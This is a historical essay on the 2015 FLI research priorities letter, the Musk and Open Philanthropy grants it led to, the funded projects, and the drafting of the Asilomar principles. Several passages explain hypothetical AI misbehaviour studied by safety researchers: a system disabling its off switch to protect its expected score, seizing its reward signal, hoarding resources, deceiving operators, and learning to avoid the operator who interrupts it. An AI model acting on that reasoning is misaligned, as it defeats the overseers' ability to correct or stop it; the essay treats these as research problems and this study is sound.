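In July 2015 FLI also organised a letter on autonomous weapons, which was Russell's idea. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive weapons that do not rely on human control. GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) reported that AI researchers at Google and Facebook had signed it, along with Musk and Hawking.

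### The authors and their short-term priorities

Stuart Russell drafted the research priorities document with Daniel Dewey of FHI and Max Tegmark of FLI. Of the three, only Russell was an established AI researcher. They credited "major input" to FLI researcher Janos Kramar and to Richard Mallah, and thanked 17 people by name for feedback. Eleven of the 17 were AI researchers, including Selman, Horvitz, Dietterich, Rossi and Demis Hassabis, the only clear deep learning specialist. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, was the only one of the 17 from MIRI or FHI. AI researchers therefore had plenty of chances to object, but most of the drafters came from FLI and FHI. Without the earlier drafts, it is hard to know what the feedback changed.

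"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" begins its short-term part with economics: which jobs machines will take over first, what will happen to wages, whether a basic income would help, and whether GDP is still a sensible measure in a heavily automated economy. It then turns to law and ethics, remarking that if driverless cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, carmakers might get "20,000 lawsuits" instead of thank-you notes. It also calls for research on privacy, autonomous weapons, and how a car should weigh a small chance of hurting someone against near-certain and expensive damage.

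The research priorities document groups computer science research under four headings, and its long-term part applies the same four to far more capable machines. It gives a plain question for three of them. In the table below, the question for the fourth, security, comes from FLI's longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*.

| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term version |
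|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | A mathematical proof that the core of an operating system will not crash | Proofs about a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again | A system that learns what people value |
| Security | How can I prevent unauthorised access? | Software that detects intruders | A "container" for an AI that may be dangerous |
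| Control | I built the system wrong; can I fix it? | A safe handover between a driverless car and its driver | A system that does not resist being switched off |

Verification and validity are easy to confuse. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For a driverless car, φ might include a dry road and ψ might be that the car always stops in time. If the road is icy, φ is false, and the car can skid even though the proof is correct.

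A system can also fail because ψ is the wrong requirement. Suppose a vacuum cleaner is required to pick up as much dirt as possible, and the room contains 100 grams. A machine that cleans the room once scores 100. A machine that cleans it ten times, emptying its container on the carpet after each round, scores 1,000. The second machine meets the requirement better, and no proof will reveal the mistake, because nobody has formally defined what the owner wanted. The example comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook, the standard introduction to AI. The textbook already included the idea of a machine that does what you asked for but not what you meant, though people often associate that idea with Bostrom.

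### Three long-term problems

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" bases its case for long-term research on only a "non-negligible" chance that researchers would build something like human-level AI in the foreseeable future. It compares the research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. It also notes that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and the later version adds that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours afterwards.

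One long-term problem is how to give a machine the right values. Economists and AI researchers often describe goals with a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is. Nobody knows how to write such a function for everything people care about. Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody could even write one for a body of law, since lawmakers assume that people with ordinary human values will interpret the laws. Rewarding a machine whenever it does well could also fail, because a clever enough machine might take control of the reward signal and ignore the task.

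Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people find rewarding from their behaviour. Suppose a system watches a woman walk to work, either by the road, which takes eight minutes, or through the park, which takes twelve. The system starts with two equally likely explanations. Either she cares only about speed and takes the park by mistake one morning in ten, or she likes the park and takes it nine mornings in ten. If she takes the park on Monday, the odds that she likes it are 9 to 1. If she takes it again on Tuesday, they rise to 81 to 1.

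A system that observes a woman walking through a park might infer that she likes the park. But she may dislike it and only be avoiding a dangerous crossing on the road. If the system's possible explanations don't include the crossing, it will become more and more confident in a wrong one. The method also assumes that people choose fairly rationally. The January version describes the observed person as a reinforcement learner, and the later version says "rational or nearly rational", which is still a generous description of most people.

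A corrigible system does not resist when people try to correct it, give it a new purpose or switch it off. A system can have an incentive to resist even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its operators. Suppose it scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 if its operators switch it off first, and there is a 30 percent chance that they will try. Its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7 if it leaves the off switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch.

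An obvious repair is to give the system 10 points for being switched off as well. It then has no reason to stop the operators, but also no reason to keep the switch working. If the programmers set the second reward a little too high, the system will try to get itself switched off, perhaps by alarming someone. Russell and colleagues thought work on this looked "tractable and useful", and suggested that researchers might design utility functions or other ways of making decisions that avoid the problem.

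Resource acquisition follows from similar reasoning. A system built to find the best possible timetable for a city's buses could test more timetables if it had more computers, and it could buy more computers if it had more money. Better information about passengers would also help. Computers, money and information would be just as useful for playing chess or designing a bridge. So a system might gather resources even if no one designed it to, and it might never have enough.

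The authors suggested remedies including goals of limited scope and steep discounting of the future. If a reward tomorrow is worth half as much as the same reward today, a reward ten days away is worth (1/2)^10, or less than a thousandth. Spending ten days collecting computers would then rarely be worthwhile, but neither would most other long projects, including many that people want done. The authors also proposed experiments on simple systems that show the behaviour these remedies were meant to prevent.

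Soares and Fallenstein (2014) of MIRI had drawn a much darker conclusion from the same premise in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that a superintelligent system would have reasons to take resources that people are using, and that most goals would "put the agent at odds with human interests" and give it reasons to deceive its operators. The research priorities document uses nearly the same reasoning but much calmer language. It introduces the idea with "it has been argued" and states that the desire for resources "could lead to undesired consequences".

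### Where the ideas came from

MIRI announced its technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* on 23 December 2014, ten days before the conference. Nate Soares wrote in a post in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* that the research priorities document "extensively" cited the agenda, which MIRI had compiled in preparation for Puerto Rico. Soares was about to become MIRI's director and had reason to emphasize this, so the citations are worth counting.

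The count below uses the 23 January 2015 version, which has 95 references. Each work counts once in the total, however often the document cites it. Works by MIRI and FHI researchers are grouped by affiliation, and all others by subject. The short-term column includes the document's introduction, and two works appear in both parts.

| Group | Total | Short-term part | Long-term part |
|---|---|---|---|
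| MIRI (one paper has an FHI co-author) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Bostrom (FHI) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other writing on very capable or self-improving AI | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| AI, computer science, mathematics and engineering, except neural networks | 42 | 26 | 17 |
| Neural networks | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Economics, law, ethics and policy | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Newspaper reports | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 95 | 58 | 39 |

Ten of the references, about a tenth of the total, are to work from MIRI and FHI. All ten are in the long-term part, where they make up a quarter of the references. Including other writing on very capable AI raises that share to about half. Soares's "extensively" is therefore fair for the long-term part but wrong for the rest of the document. A few of the works could be sorted differently (Murray Shanahan's book on the singularity could count as mainstream AI, for instance), but this wouldn't change the pattern.

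All six topics in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda also appear in the long-term part, each with a citation to MIRI. They are how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should make decisions, how it should handle uncertainty about logic and mathematics, how it can trust a smarter successor, how to make it tolerate correction, and how to teach it values. Seven of the eight MIRI papers cited belong to the collection in MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Most of them were technical reports that MIRI had published itself only weeks or months before the document, which received thousands of endorsements, cited them.

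The decision problem shows how unusual this material was. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays. If the players are two copies of one program, they will make the same choice, so cooperating leads to the better result. But standard causal reasoning treats the other copy's choice as fixed and recommends betrayal. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would get such cases right, because future AI systems may have to deal with others that can predict what they will do. In the research priorities document, this problem became one item in a long sentence on the foundations of reasoning.

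That sentence contains 11 references, including four of MIRI's eight, so counting references overstates how much of the text is about MIRI's work. The same sentence cites a 1987 paper by Horvitz and a 1995 paper by Russell on how to reason well when computing time is short, a problem AI researchers had been working on long before MIRI had a research programme. Five of the 95 references are to Russell's work and three are to Horvitz's.

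AI researchers and computer scientists also supplied much of the rest. For example, the makers of seL4, an operating system kernel, had already used formal verification to check it mathematically. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had written in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe", and both signed the 2015 letter. So some AI researchers had asked for safety work before MIRI existed, and the document's short-term half would have made sense without the theorists.

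Some paragraphs draw on both traditions. Russell and colleagues cited MIRI on the difficulty of "aligning" a powerful system's values with human ones. They cited Russell's 1998 paper and a later one by Andrew Ng and Russell on inverse reinforcement learning, a possible solution. The theorists had given a reason to want a technique that came from machine learning. The term "corrigibility" and the main paper on it, by contrast, came from three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. The only other work cited on designs that avoid the problem was by Bill Hibbard, who had also written about the dangers of AI. Russell and colleagues also connected Omohundro's and Bostrom's idea of resource acquisition to a 1995 paper on how agents arrange their surroundings to suit themselves.

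The research priorities document discusses the intelligence explosion last. It introduces the idea with two long quotations, one from the AAAI panel and one from Horvitz's account of the Stanford study, and only then mentions Bostrom's book and suggests that researchers might "extend or critique" MIRI's approach. A sceptical AI professor would have first met the theorists' most controversial idea in the words of former or current colleagues.

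FLI's companion survey was less cautious. It thanks MIRI for the technical agenda and a workshop in Oxford for expanding on it, and calls Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "excellent and seminal". It covers psychological containment, ways of detecting an AI's intent to deceive, and forecasts of how fast AI might take off. FLI wrote it partly for potential grant applicants, who therefore had a text that leaned further towards the theorists than the one attached to the letter.

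The January 2015 version ends with the hope that AI will be "aligned with human interests", the exact phrase that Soares and Fallenstein had used. Revisions later that year removed the phrase and cut seven references, but kept every reference to work by MIRI or Bostrom.

### Rational agents and deep networks

MIRI's papers and Russell's textbook both describe an intelligent machine as a rational agent, with a model of the world, a way of scoring outcomes, and a procedure for choosing actions that lead to good scores. In the short-term part of the research priorities document, Russell and colleagues hoped that engineers could build agents from separate modules, including one for the utility function, prove something about each, and combine the proofs. The rational-agent picture was as much Russell's as Yudkowsky's, so the theorists did not impose it on him, and sharing it probably helped them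 work together.

Deep networks do not fit it well, because nobody can point to the numbers inside a trained network that hold its goal, if it has one. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" praises recent successes in speech recognition and image classification, many of which came from deep learning, but never uses the term. Its three references on neural networks all concern verification, support a single clause, and date from 2010 or earlier, before the ImageNet result that had changed the field by 2015.

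"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" acknowledged that learning systems were hard to verify. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε", but the paper noted that these need "prohibitively large sample sizes". In a textbook version of the guarantee, a learner that picks one rule from N possible rules, and finds that it fits all the training examples, needs about (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. The ImageNet network of 2012 had about 60 million adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, N is 2 to the power of 1.9 billion, and ln N is about 1.3 billion. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1 percent would take more than 100 billion labelled pictures. The researchers trained the network on 1.2 million, and it still worked, for reasons this theory could not explain.

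Parts of the document do not depend on explicit utility functions. The worry about machines seizing their own reward signal applied directly to the deep networks DeepMind was already training with rewards. The document also calls for theory about systems that don't fit the usual agent model, such as "powerful prediction systems", a phrase that describes today's language models fairly well, since they are trained to predict text.

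*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* came closest to the deep learning researchers' own work in a passage on generalisation. A network that learns what a happy person is from photographs of people smiling may do well on new photographs but then rate a painted clown as the happiest person. The document raised the question of how such learned concepts would hold up in "radically new contexts". In January 2015 it said that little work existed on this question, and it cited only one paper, by the physicist Max Tegmark. Anyone with a trained network could begin to study the question, and researchers took it up the following year in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

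## Who received the money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy

Four days after FLI released the open letter, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He said he was committing the money because he agreed with "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*).

Musk cited the researchers' signatures when he gave $10 million for a research programme less than a week after the letter. He hardly needed persuading that AI could be dangerous. He had endorsed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), and had spoken at the Puerto Rico session on the intelligence explosion. The letter probably gave him a reason he could state in public and some assurance that good researchers would apply.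 This still fits the view that AI researchers lent legitimacy, since they had signed a mild letter and the donor who cited their signatures held much stronger views.

### The call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a call for proposals the same month. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the first round would give about $6 million to universities and other nonprofits for projects of up to three years. Project grants would range from about $100,000 to $500,000. FLI also offered up to $1.5 million for a research centre on AI policy and forecasting.

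The computer science topics came from the research priorities document: verification, validity, security and control. Applicants could propose anything that would make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. But in judging proposals, FLI gave priority to work that would still help if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", which was the theorists' main concern.

About 300 applicants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words by the 1 March deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) reported that they asked for roughly $100 million in total and that FLI invited "roughly the strongest quarter" to write full proposals of up to 15 pages. The review panel met in late June, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, about one in eight of the original applicants.

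The three hundred applications suggest a good deal of interest in AI safety, though they may overstate it, because university researchers are always looking for funding and needed to write only a page for a chance at several hundred thousand dollars.

### Terms that favoured small budgets

Much of what is known about the grant process comes from GiveWell, the charity evaluator that ran Open Philanthropy at the time. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes three terms that affected who applied and how much they requested.

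Musk's money had to be spent evenly, $2 million in each of three years. If the panel had chosen one-year projects costing $500,000 and three-year projects costing $1.5 million a year, spending would have fallen to $1.5 million in the second and third years, leaving $1 million of the $6 million unused. Open Philanthropy's staff therefore asked applicants with shorter projects to spread them over more time, and many agreed.

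FLI also limited overheads, the charge that universities add for buildings and administration, to 15 percent. American universities often charge the federal government 50 percent or more. Research worth about $217,000 costs $250,000 with overheads of 15 percent and about $337,000 with overheads of 55 percent. The limit made FLI's money go further, but a university might lose money by accepting a grant. Some applicants did not know whether they should negotiate the terms with their institutions.

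FLI emailed the finalists to ask them to do whatever they could to lower their budgets. It told them that a $250,000 proposal was much more likely to succeed than a $500,000 one, and that a $100,000 proposal was more likely still.

The applicants seem to have followed this advice. Five of the 32 project grants were between $98,000 and $101,000, and seven were for exactly $200,000. The largest was $342,727, well below the $500,000 limit, and the median was about $130,000. Open Philanthropy wrote in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that it was surprised by how cheap some projects were. Many lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost.

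Open Philanthropy had followed the applications from the start and concluded that $6 million would not cover all the good ones. Around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million more, and it eventually gave $1,186,000. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Its grant was almost exactly the cost of eight average-sized project grants, though FLI might have funded some of those eight winners without it by trimming other budgets.

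### The 37 awards

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists all the awards, which total $6,704,830. The table below sorts them by the recipient's main affiliation and the project's subject. Owain Evans and Paul Christiano have their own row because both did technical AI research and had close ties to the theorists. The "allies" worked on AI risk or reasoning-skills training at organisations close to MIRI and FHI, or ran programmes for such organisations.

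| Recipients | Awards | Technical research | Forecasting, strategy and AI policy | Economics, law and ethics | Education | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and computer science researchers | 23 | $3,284,621 | – | $394,000 | – | $3,678,621 | 54.9% |
| MIRI, FHI and CSER | 3 | $250,000 | $1,549,310 | – | – | $1,799,310 | 26.8% |
| Evans and Christiano | 2 | $277,212 | – | – | – | $277,212 | 4.1% |
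| Allies of the risk theorists | 5 | $20,000 | $219,670 | – | $199,807 | $439,477 | 6.6% |
| Economists, ethicists and policy scholars | 4 | – | – | $510,210 | – | $510,210 | 7.6% |
| Total | 37 | $3,831,833 | $1,768,980 | $904,210 | $199,807 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

Some awards could fit another category. Vincent Conitzer and Daniel Weld, for instance, each received $200,000 to build ethical constraints into AI systems, which this report counts as technical research. Reclassifying such awards would not change the main result. AI and computer science researchers received 86 percent of the money for technical work, while the risk theorists and their allies received all the money for forecasting, strategy, and education.

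Most of the theorists' share came from a single award of $1.5 million, the most the call allowed, to Bostrom for a centre run jointly by FHI in Oxford and CSER in Cambridge. The University of Oxford said the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI. Without this award, AI and computer science researchers would have received 71 percent of the total. The centre was also meant to do some technical research, so the table probably counts some of the theorists' technical funding as strategy funding.

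The theory-first researchers at MIRI received less. Benja Fallenstein received $250,000 for MIRI's technical agenda, including better models of agents that do not resist correction. Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a MIRI project that studied when human-level AI might arrive. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this grant and a smaller one from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. MIRI's two awards made up 4.5 percent of the total, though MIRI also took part in two collaborative grants.

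FLI had expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent on education. Education received 3 percent, and most of the difference went to technical research and policy. The two education grants paid for training in reasoning skills, one for AI researchers and one through a summer programme.

### What the researchers proposed

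Stuart Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727, for work on value alignment. Francesca Rossi received the second largest, $275,000, for building safety constraints and ethical principles into systems that make collective decisions. Siegel reported when Musk made his pledge that both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. They were distinguished researchers who had done relevant work, and they might well have won without that connection. But FLI was about as close to the AI researchers it funded as it was to the theorists.

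Many of the other AI researchers proposed work on problems that people could recognise without having read Bostrom. Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 to make AI systems more predictable by detecting their failures. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 to make robots explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University received the same amount for work on what he called "unknown unknowns". A driverless car can allow for a pedestrian who might or might not cross, because its designers knew about pedestrians. Dietterich wanted a system that would notice when it met something its designers had never considered, avoid unsafe actions, and ask people for help.

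Other projects were closer to the theorists' concerns. Christiano received $50,000 to study a system that does what its human operator would have done if she had been involved, according to his summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Such a system would be faster than one that needs her approval for every decision, and could be safer than one that pursues a fixed goal without supervision. But it might predict her wrongly, and some tasks would be too complicated for her to judge without help. Christiano proposed to work on both problems.

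Two AI and computer science researchers received a total of $233,400 for work on machines that rewrite themselves. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge, who had already worked with MIRI, received $36,750 to build software for studying MIRI's proposed ways around Gödel's theorem. Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, received $196,650 for an approach that openly conflicted with MIRI's. According to the project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, mathematical proofs about such machines rest on unrealistic assumptions and end up "not proving much at all". Steunebrink wanted a machine to change itself in small, reversible steps, keep the changes that worked in practice and undo the rest. He took the theorists' question seriously but rejected their method, so it is hard to say that he merely lent them his name.

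### Deep learning and the reviewers

GiveWell found deep learning "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Only one of the 37 titles mentions deep networks. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech received $121,642, less than 2 percent of the money, for "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong". But some other projects, including Liang's, developed methods that also work on deep networks.

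GiveWell suspected that the terms were partly to blame. The proposals were long, and the grants were small and shrank further under pressure to cut budgets. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds, and several others told Open Philanthropy that they had considered withdrawing. GiveWell never had the chance to ask those who withdrew why they did, so this remains a guess. Another likely reason is that many leading deep learning researchers worked for companies such as Google and Facebook, while the call was for nonprofits, and these researchers had little need of $100,000 from FLI.

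One of the reviewers, Dario Amodei, knew deep learning well. He was then a researcher at Baidu and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, of which ten advanced and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, though it was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him, so four of the 37 funded projects may have depended on his support. But he was on the panel because Open Philanthropy, which was already concerned about AI risk, had brought him in.

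The AI risk field was small, and the people involved in the grants process had many other ties to one another. Daniel Dewey of FHI, who had helped write the research priorities document, also helped run the grants competition in which FHI won the largest award. He was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision to contribute. GiveWell disclosed that five applicants had worked for or been associated with FHI, that MIRI's former director was by then working for GiveWell, and that MIRI's director at the time, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy.

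None of this shows that anyone received money unfairly. The field was so small that a funder who knew the subject could hardly avoid knowing the applicants. GiveWell thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety groups, but it had taken part in the process itself, and some applicants worried about who was on the panel.

### What the projects produced

The winners had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops by the end of 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). They reported another 33 papers in 2017, the year that began with their workshop at Asilomar. These counts mean little by themselves, because researchers often credit a grant with anything it helped to pay for. But several of the papers took a new approach to old worries about AI.

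"The Off-Switch Game" (2017), which the Future of Life Institute listed under Russell's grant, is probably the clearest example. It addresses the problem of a machine that resists being switched off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues proposed making the machine uncertain about what its owner wants.

Suppose a robot estimates a 60 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it leaves the switch alone and waits, an owner who knows whether the plan is good will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, the highest of the three.

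The advantage shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice one time in five, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than 2. If she is wrong two times in five, waiting is worth no more than going ahead. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, so it might have no reason to leave the switch working. The result gives researchers a model they can analyse and extend, but it does not solve the problem in general. It came from an AI researcher's group and addressed a worry that the theorists had raised.

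Bostrom's grant supported a related paper, "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. Suppose a delivery robot learns from rewards, and its operator stops it whenever it gets too close to a busy road. The robot gets less reward on that route, so it may learn to avoid the route, or even the operator. Armstrong and Orseau worked out how to keep such interruptions from affecting what a system learns to do. FLI was pleased with the result, and said in its report that DeepMind's involvement had helped "to mainstream concerns around scalable control".

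Evans worked on a weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, its assumption that people act rationally. If a man plans to write every evening but watches videos instead, a system that assumes he is rational will infer that he prefers videos. Evans and his colleagues built models that allowed for the possibility that a person was impulsive or mistaken about the facts, so the system could infer that the man wanted to write but kept giving in to temptation. FLI called this a step towards "the now-classic vision of coherent extrapolated volition". Coherent extrapolated volition, which few machine learning researchers would have considered a classic idea, was Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer.

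MIRI's researchers used part of their grant for a paper on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi might reasonably give a 10 percent chance that it is a 7, and the method improves such estimates with more computation. The work was mathematical and did not involve a trained network, but MIRI hoped it would eventually help an AI reason about its successors.

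Liang's group, by contrast, studied trained systems directly. Pang Wei Koh and Liang found a way to estimate which training examples most affected a given prediction without retraining the system. If a program mistakes a dog for a fish, a researcher could use the method to look for mislabelled photographs that might have caused the error.

Some other papers had a weaker connection to safety. The 2016 report includes one by Aijun Bai and Russell on searching through possible actions more efficiently, and describes it as giving artificial agents "further foresight". That sounds a lot like work to make AI more capable, which the call had excluded from funding.

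### Open Philanthropy's second look

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme in April 2017, a year and a half after the projects began. By then it had hired Dewey, who helped assess the competition he had helped run. FLI's staff also read the review before publication. Both facts probably made the review kinder, so its criticisms deserve some weight.

Dewey thought that four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. Open Philanthropy was less impressed by six projects on policy and strategy, which it probably would not have funded. Of the eight projects that had been below the cut-off, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy said it had not examined any of the projects in depth.

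Eight more grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and that overlapped heavily with the risk theorists. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. It did not name them, but the three middle rows of the table above also contain eight awards, excluding the two education grants. If these are the same eight, the money did little to change what the theorists worked on, and any change in direction must have been mostly among the AI researchers.

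Some of the AI researchers may not have changed direction. Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done regardless. It did not say how many projects it had in mind. If there were many, the programme relabelled existing research as AI safety, which would have made the field look larger and more respectable without greatly changing the problems it studied.

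The review also credited the programme with prompting researchers in neighbouring fields to think about safety, and with "increasing the perceived legitimacy and necessity of AI safety research". According to the review, the size of each effect was unknown, as was how much Open Philanthropy's money had added.

Open Philanthropy reported that a programme director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of academic computer science, had contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter. Russell then pushed for language similar to FLI's in one of the NSF's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him had more influence over government funding than it had thought. It also wondered whether the competition had helped inspire a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but had no specific evidence of a connection.

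FLI had funded the longer projects through a series of one-year grants, which made it hard for researchers to plan and hire. Open Philanthropy thought multi-year grants would have been easier for them. GiveWell had already decided in 2015 that, in any future competition, people from the relevant academic field should check messages to applicants before they went out. Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth the time he had spent on it.

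### How much FLI paid, and the later rounds

FLI has given several totals for the 2015 grants. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015), published that July, gives FLI's plan as about $7 million over three years. FLI's 2015 annual report gives $7.1 million, but the awards it lists add up to $6.7 million. FLI's current page on the programme gives $6.5 million.

Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution made a total of $7,186,000 available, close to the $7.1 million figure. FLI probably could not allocate all of Musk's share because of the rule about equal yearly spending. FLI recommended the $6.7 million on 1 July 2015, but the later instalments depended on progress, so the final amount could easily have been lower.

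FLI's later figure of $6.5 million for the total paid in these grants is probably right, judging by its annual accounts. The institute spent about $2.6 million on AI research in 2015, $2.2 million in 2016 and $1.2 million in 2017, about $6 million in all, and almost all of it went to the grants. In 2018 it spent roughly another $2.25 million on AI research. Most of FLI's spending that year went to a second group of grant winners, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), which leaves between $250,000 and $750,000 for the first group. That puts the total paid to the first group between $6.2 million and $6.7 million.

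The second group shared $2 million, again from Musk. This time FLI asked for research on artificial general intelligence, because it considered research on nearer-term safety "more firmly established". It received 181 applications for a total of $47 million and chose ten. About 71 percent of the money went to AI researchers and cognitive scientists at universities, including Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Shane Legg's thesis on machine superintelligence. Another quarter went to Evans and to Allan Dafoe's programme on AI governance, both with ties to FHI. MIRI did not receive a grant.

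Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, said that both rounds came out of Musk's original $10 million. Together they account for at most $8 million of it. The Musk Foundation gave FLI another $4 million in 2021, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022), but it is unclear whether any of this was part of the pledge. By then FLI no longer depended on Musk. In 2021 it began a $25 million grants programme with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

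## How the Asilomar principles were written, agreed and criticised

In 2015 FLI gave AI researchers a finished letter to sign. At Asilomar in January 2017, it instead gave its guests draft principles and asked them to debate the wording, propose others and vote. The 23 that remained became the Asilomar AI Principles. Many AI researchers signed them even though, unlike the letter, they mention superintelligence and existential risk.

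### From a first list to a vote

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the institute's staff began by reading existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiling a long list of opinions about how people should manage it. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of principles. Before the conference they surveyed the guests, collected suggestions and revised the list heavily.

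At Asilomar the guests discussed the new list in small groups. They added several principles, improved others, and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed everyone on each version and kept only principles that at least 90 percent supported.

FLI wrote the first draft and ran the vote, and the guests had two chances to change the text in between. It is hard to tell how much they changed, because FLI's account leaves out which principles came from the groups, which versions failed and how many people answered the final survey.

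Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who took part, called the Asilomar principles "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he mentioned principles from Stanford, the White House and the IEEE, an engineers' association. He signed partly because FLI was consolidating other people's lists rather than adding another.

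Some of FLI's own wording also survived. Three of the four questions in the principle on research funding closely match session headings in the conference programme that Conn posted. The economics session, for example, was about growing prosperity through automation "without leaving people lacking income or purpose", and the principle has "while maintaining people's resources and purpose". The fourth question, about which values AI should have and what its legal and ethical status should be, has no counterpart in the programme, so it may have come from the guests.

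The guests had little time to discuss the principles. The main conference had two two-hour breakout sessions, so a group that spent both on the principles and covered all 23 had about ten minutes for each. Scott Alexander, writing in Slate Star Codex, remembered only one lunch session on them, which would cut that to about five.

Alexander also described how differently the tables behaved. He called his own table's moderator a Harvard philosophy professor; this was probably Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement. The moderator explained the moral thinking behind each suggestion, encouraged debate, and led the table to what seemed in hindsight "the obviously correct answer". Friends at other tables told Alexander of reactions from rolled eyes to deep emotional investment, and his girlfriend reported that some tables "did everything short of come to blows". He was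 writing for comic effect, but Gizmodo also reported that the discussions were often contentious. A good moderator could probably sway a whole table, so the votes that followed were not entirely independent.

### The text

FLI sorted the principles into three groups: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The table paraphrases the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

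| Group | Principle | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1. Research Goal | Beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence |
| | 2. Research Funding | Money for research on beneficial use alongside investment in AI |
| | 3. Science-Policy Link | Constructive exchange between researchers and policymakers |
| | 4. Research Culture | Cooperation, trust and transparency among developers |
| | 5. Race Avoidance | Cooperation between teams so that nobody cuts corners on safety |
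| Ethics and values | 6. Safety | Safe and secure systems for as long as they run, verifiably so where feasible |
| | 7. Failure Transparency | A way to find out why a system caused harm |
| | 8. Judicial Transparency | Explanations of automated court decisions that a human authority can audit |
| | 9. Responsibility | A moral stake for builders in the uses and misuses of their systems |
| | 10. Value Alignment | Highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour agree with human values |
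| | 11. Human Values | Respect for dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| | 12. Personal Privacy | People's control over the data they generate |
| | 13. Liberty and Privacy | No unreasonable loss of liberty through AI's use of personal data |
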